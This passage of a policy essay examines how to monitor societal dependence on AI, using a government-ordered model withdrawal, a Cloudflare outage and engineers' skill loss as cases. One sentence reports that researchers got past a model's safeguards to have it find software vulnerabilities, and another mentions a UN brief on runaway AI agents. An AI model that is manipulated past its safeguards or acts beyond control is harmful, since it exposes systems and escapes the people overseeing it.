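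Both offices could add a question on whether the business could operate for three days without AI. This is probably the cheapest way to start measuring dependence, although the answers would be opinions until someone tested them with drills. Eurostat would also have to extend its survey to hospitals.

### The UN Panel on continuous measurement

The UN Panel discusses this kind of data in its report under the heading "continuous measurement", which means tracking how an AI system behaves after release, with real users and real tasks. The Panel's members suggest three sources: anonymised usage totals from developers, incident reports, and outcomes that users report themselves.

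They also identify two obstacles. The first is that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so each company chooses its own categories. One may count a nurse's question about a drug as health advice and another as office work. A monitor couldn't add up such figures to find out how much nursing depends on AI.

The other obstacle is that developers can see little of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If all of a country's hospitals moved from a commercial service to a downloaded model, the developers' figures would show hospital use falling to zero, even though the hospitals would depend on AI as much as before.

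Incident reports have gaps too. The Panel's members point out that providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents in the EU. But Shelby notes that a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the main obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

Even without these obstacles, continuous measurement in the Panel's sense would cover only part of dependence, because it tracks how an AI system behaves while in use. To cover the rest, a monitor would have to keep observing users after the AI is switched off.

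### Case 1: two models withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

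The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

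The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. An indicator of reliance on foreign suppliers would have missed this risk, because it would have recorded an American hospital using Fable 5 as dependent on a domestic company.

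Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it for them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, a little over 18 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

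**Who was affected.** In its statement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who could have used it, because three days is a very short time for so many to start. The figure doesn't show how many relied on it.

The trade publication CXM (2026) quotes the British MP Alistair Carns, who wrote that British companies had been testing the withdrawn model and British hospitals had been piloting it. A hospital can usually stop a pilot, so this is evidence of interest more than of dependence.

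The consultancy Gartner advised clients to list every process that used the two models and rank each by how critical it was and how much it relied on them. Gartner also advised finding out which teams had built their working practices around the models. This was good advice, but it would have been much more useful before 12 June, because a firm that compiles such a list during a withdrawal loses time it could spend on switching.

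The best evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Programmers propose changes to shared projects on the website GitHub through "pull requests", which someone accepts by merging them. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line naming the model it used. Hua used these lines to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and whose lines never named Fable 5.

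| Period | Share of the 297 developers' requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | 0.9% |
| Fable 5 available again, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

The developers switched within a day, mostly to Opus 4.8, which they named in 74.6% of their requests during the withdrawal. Their work continued much as before. The share of their requests that projects merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. Each developer opened about five requests a day before, during and after the withdrawal, including those with no named model.

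This is direct evidence of a short substitution time, the indicator that was missing from the outage calculation. It supports the argument that many customers can simply change models. Most of these developers didn't even return to Fable 5 when they could, perhaps because Opus 4.8 was good enough for the work they had. (Anthropic also limited how much of Fable 5 its subscribers could use after 7 July without paying extra.)

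The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of withdrawal. Three days is too short a time to become dependent on a model. The developers had used other models the week before, and no employer had yet reorganised an office around this one. The developers also switched to another model from the same company, which the order did not cover. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have forced them to change supplier, and perhaps tools as well.

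The merge rate is also a weak sign that the work was good. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. As Hua acknowledges, a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished.

If many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8 at once, they could have slowed it down for everyone. Hua compares the two groups on the same days, which removes any such slowdown from the results because it would have affected both groups. That is the right choice for finding out which model helps developers more, but a monitor would have to measure the slowdown to learn whether the remaining models have enough spare capacity.

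**What a yearly assessment would have shown.** The Safety Report's last edition had appeared in February, and the UN Panel's report came out on 1 July, the day access returned. The UN Panel's report predicts that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". This was right, and a government that read it could start looking for alternatives. But a health ministry couldn't learn from such a general warning which of its hospitals are exposed.

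With a register of critical services, the ministry could have found the affected hospitals on the first evening. Hua did the main collection of GitHub data in November, but the requests had been public since June. A monitor that ran the same search every week could have reported by about 22 June, nine days before the models returned, that programmers had switched without much trouble.

Only the US government and Anthropic could restore the models. A health ministry could have told hospitals to pause their pilots and checked whether their replacement was safe. Figures on how users coped might also have helped other governments argue for an exemption, although they would have weakened the case if they showed that most users had coped.

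A similar withdrawal could happen again. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that an administrative order can remove a model from customers at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in their contracts. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the US government has since developed a framework for access to advanced models but had not published it by mid-October. Until the government publishes it, outsiders can't be sure which models it covers. A monitor could still measure who a withdrawal would affect.

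### Case 2: an outage that hit rival AI services together

Cloudflare protects websites from attacks and speeds up their traffic, and about a fifth of all websites use it. On 18 November 2025, its network began to fail at 11:20 UTC. According to the company, a change to a database had doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors. The software crashed because the file exceeded a limit. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally at 17:06.

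The services hit included both ChatGPT and Claude. A hospital that used one and kept the other in reserve would have had separate contracts with two suppliers of unrelated models, but its staff could have found both websites unavailable at the same time. This is the shared-supplier problem from the outage calculation, except that the shared supplier here would not appear on a list of AI developers or chip makers. Downdetector, a public website for checking whether other services are down, also depended on that company and was disrupted.

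A yearly availability figure would hardly have registered any of this. The whole incident lasted 5 hours and 46 minutes. If a service was down for that long and worked for the rest of the year, its availability would be:

*1 − (5.77 hours ÷ 8,760 hours) = 99.93%*

About 70 five-minute interruptions would give the same result, although a hospital could probably ignore most of them. An outage indicator should therefore record the longest interruption and which services failed together, as well as the total time lost.

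The incident happened just early enough to be covered in the 2026 Safety Report, but the figures in the report's passage on single points of failure don't include outages. A future assessment could explain well how a shared supplier undermines a backup, but the next outage might happen long before that assessment reached the hospital.

A monitor could send the same simple request to every leading AI service each minute. On 18 November it would have shown within minutes that competitors were failing together, which points to a shared cause. This would have helped a hospital decide to switch to paper at once instead of trying its reserve supplier. Few ministries could have done anything else in three hours, and Cloudflare's engineers already knew about the problem.

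The monitor would be more useful before and after the outage than during it. Before it, a register that included internet companies as well as models could have shown that the two services shared a supplier. Afterwards, hospitals and banks could have reported in a short survey what had stopped and whether their fallback had worked. The public record of this outage covers what went wrong at Cloudflare in excellent detail but has very little on what its customers' customers couldn't do. Leaving the survey until an annual report will produce worse answers, because memories fade and staff move on.

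Some failures don't show up as outages. Hua notes that a quality problem in Anthropic's coding tool lasted from 16 to 20 April 2026 and affected two versions of Claude, just after the newer one came out. The tool could still answer, so a test that only checked for a response would have missed the problem. Hua suggests the problem as one possible reason for a dip in merged requests after that release, but the dip was too small to distinguish from chance. To catch such failures, a monitor would have to check the answers, for instance by giving each service the same tasks every day.

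### Case 3: software engineers gradually losing unaided skill

No single event, such as an order or a crash, marks the point when a profession can no longer work without AI. Software engineers are a useful test case because they adopted AI early and leave unusually good public records of their work. If existing data can't detect a loss of skill among them, it is even less likely to detect one among nurses.

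Surveys provide some warning signs. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), software engineers frequently reported behaviour associated with dependence on language models. When asked about working without a model, one participant said tasks would take longer, and another expected to be less efficient "having to find everything by myself". They mainly connected dependence with losing speed.

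That is reassuring if they are right, because a slow engineer can still repair a payment system. But people are poor judges of skills they haven't used for a while. An engineer who expects the repair to take two hours instead of one may no longer be able to do it at all, and a questionnaire can't show which is true.

The public code records don't help much either. In the week before the model upgrades that Hua studied, projects merged 94.5% of developers' requests within seven days. Since the developers approve nearly all of their own requests, that share could stay the same while their ability to write or check code without AI declined. The decline could even help keep the share high, because an engineer who has lost the skill to find faults will see fewer reasons to reject the AI's work.

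A yearly assessment could review the studies of skill loss and conclude that the danger was real, but it couldn't show how much skill the engineers who maintain a country's payment systems had lost unless someone had tested them more than once.

A monitor would have to create the alarm that events don't provide. Suppose it tests 500 of these engineers every six months, with new people each time, and records how many can repair a realistic fault without AI. It decides in advance to warn the financial regulator if the share falls below 80% in two rounds running. The second round is there because a single result can be low by chance:

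| True share who can make the repair | Chance that one round is below 80% | Chance that two in a row are |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 11% | 1% |
| 76% | 98% | 96% |

The rule rarely raises a false alarm when the true share is 82%, and it almost always raises an alarm when the share is 76%. However, the regulator has to wait one more round for confirmation, which takes six months if tests are twice a year and a year if they are annual.

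Choosing 80% is the difficult part, because the right figure depends on how many engineers a bank needs on duty in a crisis. But a doubtful threshold that people can see and dispute is better than none. Without one, each year's small decline looks much like the last, and nobody has a particular reason to act.

Who would act on a warning is less clear for software engineers than in the other cases. A bank supervisor could require drills, and medical regulators could do something similar for doctors. Airline pilots already have to prove their skills in simulators at regular intervals. But most countries have no licensing body for software engineers, so a warning about the profession in general would go to employers, many of whom would prefer to leave training the next generation to competitors.

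### Whether frequent assessments would be enough

Supporters of the existing bodies can point out that they have become much faster. The UN Panel published its brief on runaway AI agents less than three months after the incident. Its members write in the United Nations report that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Giving the task to a body that governments already know would be cheaper than founding another, and ministries would not have one more report to read.

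The withdrawal of Fable 5 gives this position some support. Hua's study needed no subpoena or access to company records. If a researcher had done the same work in July, the Panel could have written a brief by September on how programmers had coped, and governments would probably have learned most of what a monitor could have told them about that group.

But the brief would have depended on someone choosing to do the study, and on how the software happened to be designed. Claude's coding tool can label the work it produces, whereas a hospital's records system leaves no public trace of the model it uses. Even among programmers, only about 1% of merged requests made with Anthropic's tool have descriptions that name a model, and that share fell during the withdrawal.

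Publishing more often helps when evidence exists that experts haven't yet reviewed. In the software engineers' case there is no evidence, so the Panel could publish a brief every week and still have nothing to report on how many of them could repair a payment system. An assessment body could order the tests itself, but once it repeated them on a fixed schedule and sent warnings to a regulator, it would be running a monitor. The question would then be which institution should run the monitor, not whether assessment can replace it.

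### Whether existing bodies could do the monitoring

Another view is that governments already have enough institutions to monitor dependence on AI. Statistics offices have permanent staff and experience keeping definitions stable, and many can compel businesses to answer. Sector regulators know which services matter and can order a firm to fix a weakness. A new international monitor could not compel answers or order fixes, and it might spend its first years negotiating for data that these bodies could collect much sooner.

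Shelby makes a version of this argument for finance. British regulators have declined to write special rules for AI, partly because the technology changes within months, and instead rely on existing resilience rules that already cover it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has covered AI at EU financial firms since January 2025. On this view, a bank that waits for AI rules before mapping its dependence on AI misunderstands its existing obligations.

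This is convincing about regulators' powers but less so about how they work in practice. Shelby describes how AI often enters a firm unnoticed, when a supplier adds it to a product or a team connects it to a process without recording it. The staff who check that AI is fair and accurate rarely share a register with those who plan for disruptions. A regulator may therefore have the right to see a list of the firm's AI uses when no such list exists.

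Coverage is a bigger problem than law. The bank in Shelby's analysis has a supervisor that asks about disruption, but many hospitals and most schools have no such supervisor. A financial regulator can't learn from banks which suppliers they share with the ambulance service. In the Fable 5 case, the order came from one country, the hospitals piloting a withdrawn model were in another, and no sector regulator could see both.

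Existing bodies could collect nearly all the data needed to fill these gaps if they asked the same questions. A small team could then combine the totals and look for shared suppliers, so a large new organisation isn't necessary. The OECD might be a natural host, since it already collects reports of AI incidents and works with national statistics offices. Making someone responsible for the work matters more than whether it is called a new monitor or a new task for an existing body.

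### What only an assessment can do

A monitor that combined these figures would still need people to decide what they mean. For example, all 297 programmers lost a model they had been using, yet most seem to have lost very little work. The withdrawal would look serious if all of them counted as "affected" and trivial if only those whose work stopped did. Each definition is reasonable for some purposes, so somebody has to choose one and defend it. An international group of experts can do this and be less suspected of self-interest than a developer or a government whose companies sell the models.

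Experts are also needed to judge causes. The flat merge rate could mean that the two models were interchangeable for everyday programming. Hua favours this explanation, and cites a survey of Anthropic staff in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. But the merge rate could also be a poor measure, because it had little room to rise. Hua therefore checked the share of requests merged within an hour, which also stayed flat, even though it started at about 75% and had more room to rise.

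Other research is mixed. Hua cites a study that found Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT left the overall output of experienced developers unchanged. Yet an experiment with consultants, analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by about 8%. Scientific assessments routinely weigh such results against each other. A monitor that published the merge rate every week would have shown governments little change, and some might have concluded that nobody depended on AI.

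Assessments can also give a finding political standing. A minister who wants to make hospitals pay for drills will face objections from people who see only the cost. They can easily dismiss a chart from one researcher or a small monitoring team, but a conclusion that 40 experts from every region have examined is harder to dismiss. However, American opposition to the UN Panel limits its authority in the United States, where many of the suppliers are based.

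That authority would weaken if the Panel both ran the indicators and judged their quality. It would have a reason to defend a weak indicator, and governments would lose the most obvious critic of it. Having separate bodies do the two jobs avoids this problem, which is the best argument for treating assessment and monitoring as complements.

The risk with two bodies is that each waits for the other. The experts report that data are missing, while statistics offices hesitate to ask about dependence before experts have agreed on a definition. An imperfect question would be enough to end the wait. If Eurostat and the Census Bureau added the three-day question next year, the answers would be rough, but in the next assessment the experts could examine how people had understood the question and propose a better one. If the surveys asked both versions for a time, the first answers would still serve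 as a baseline.
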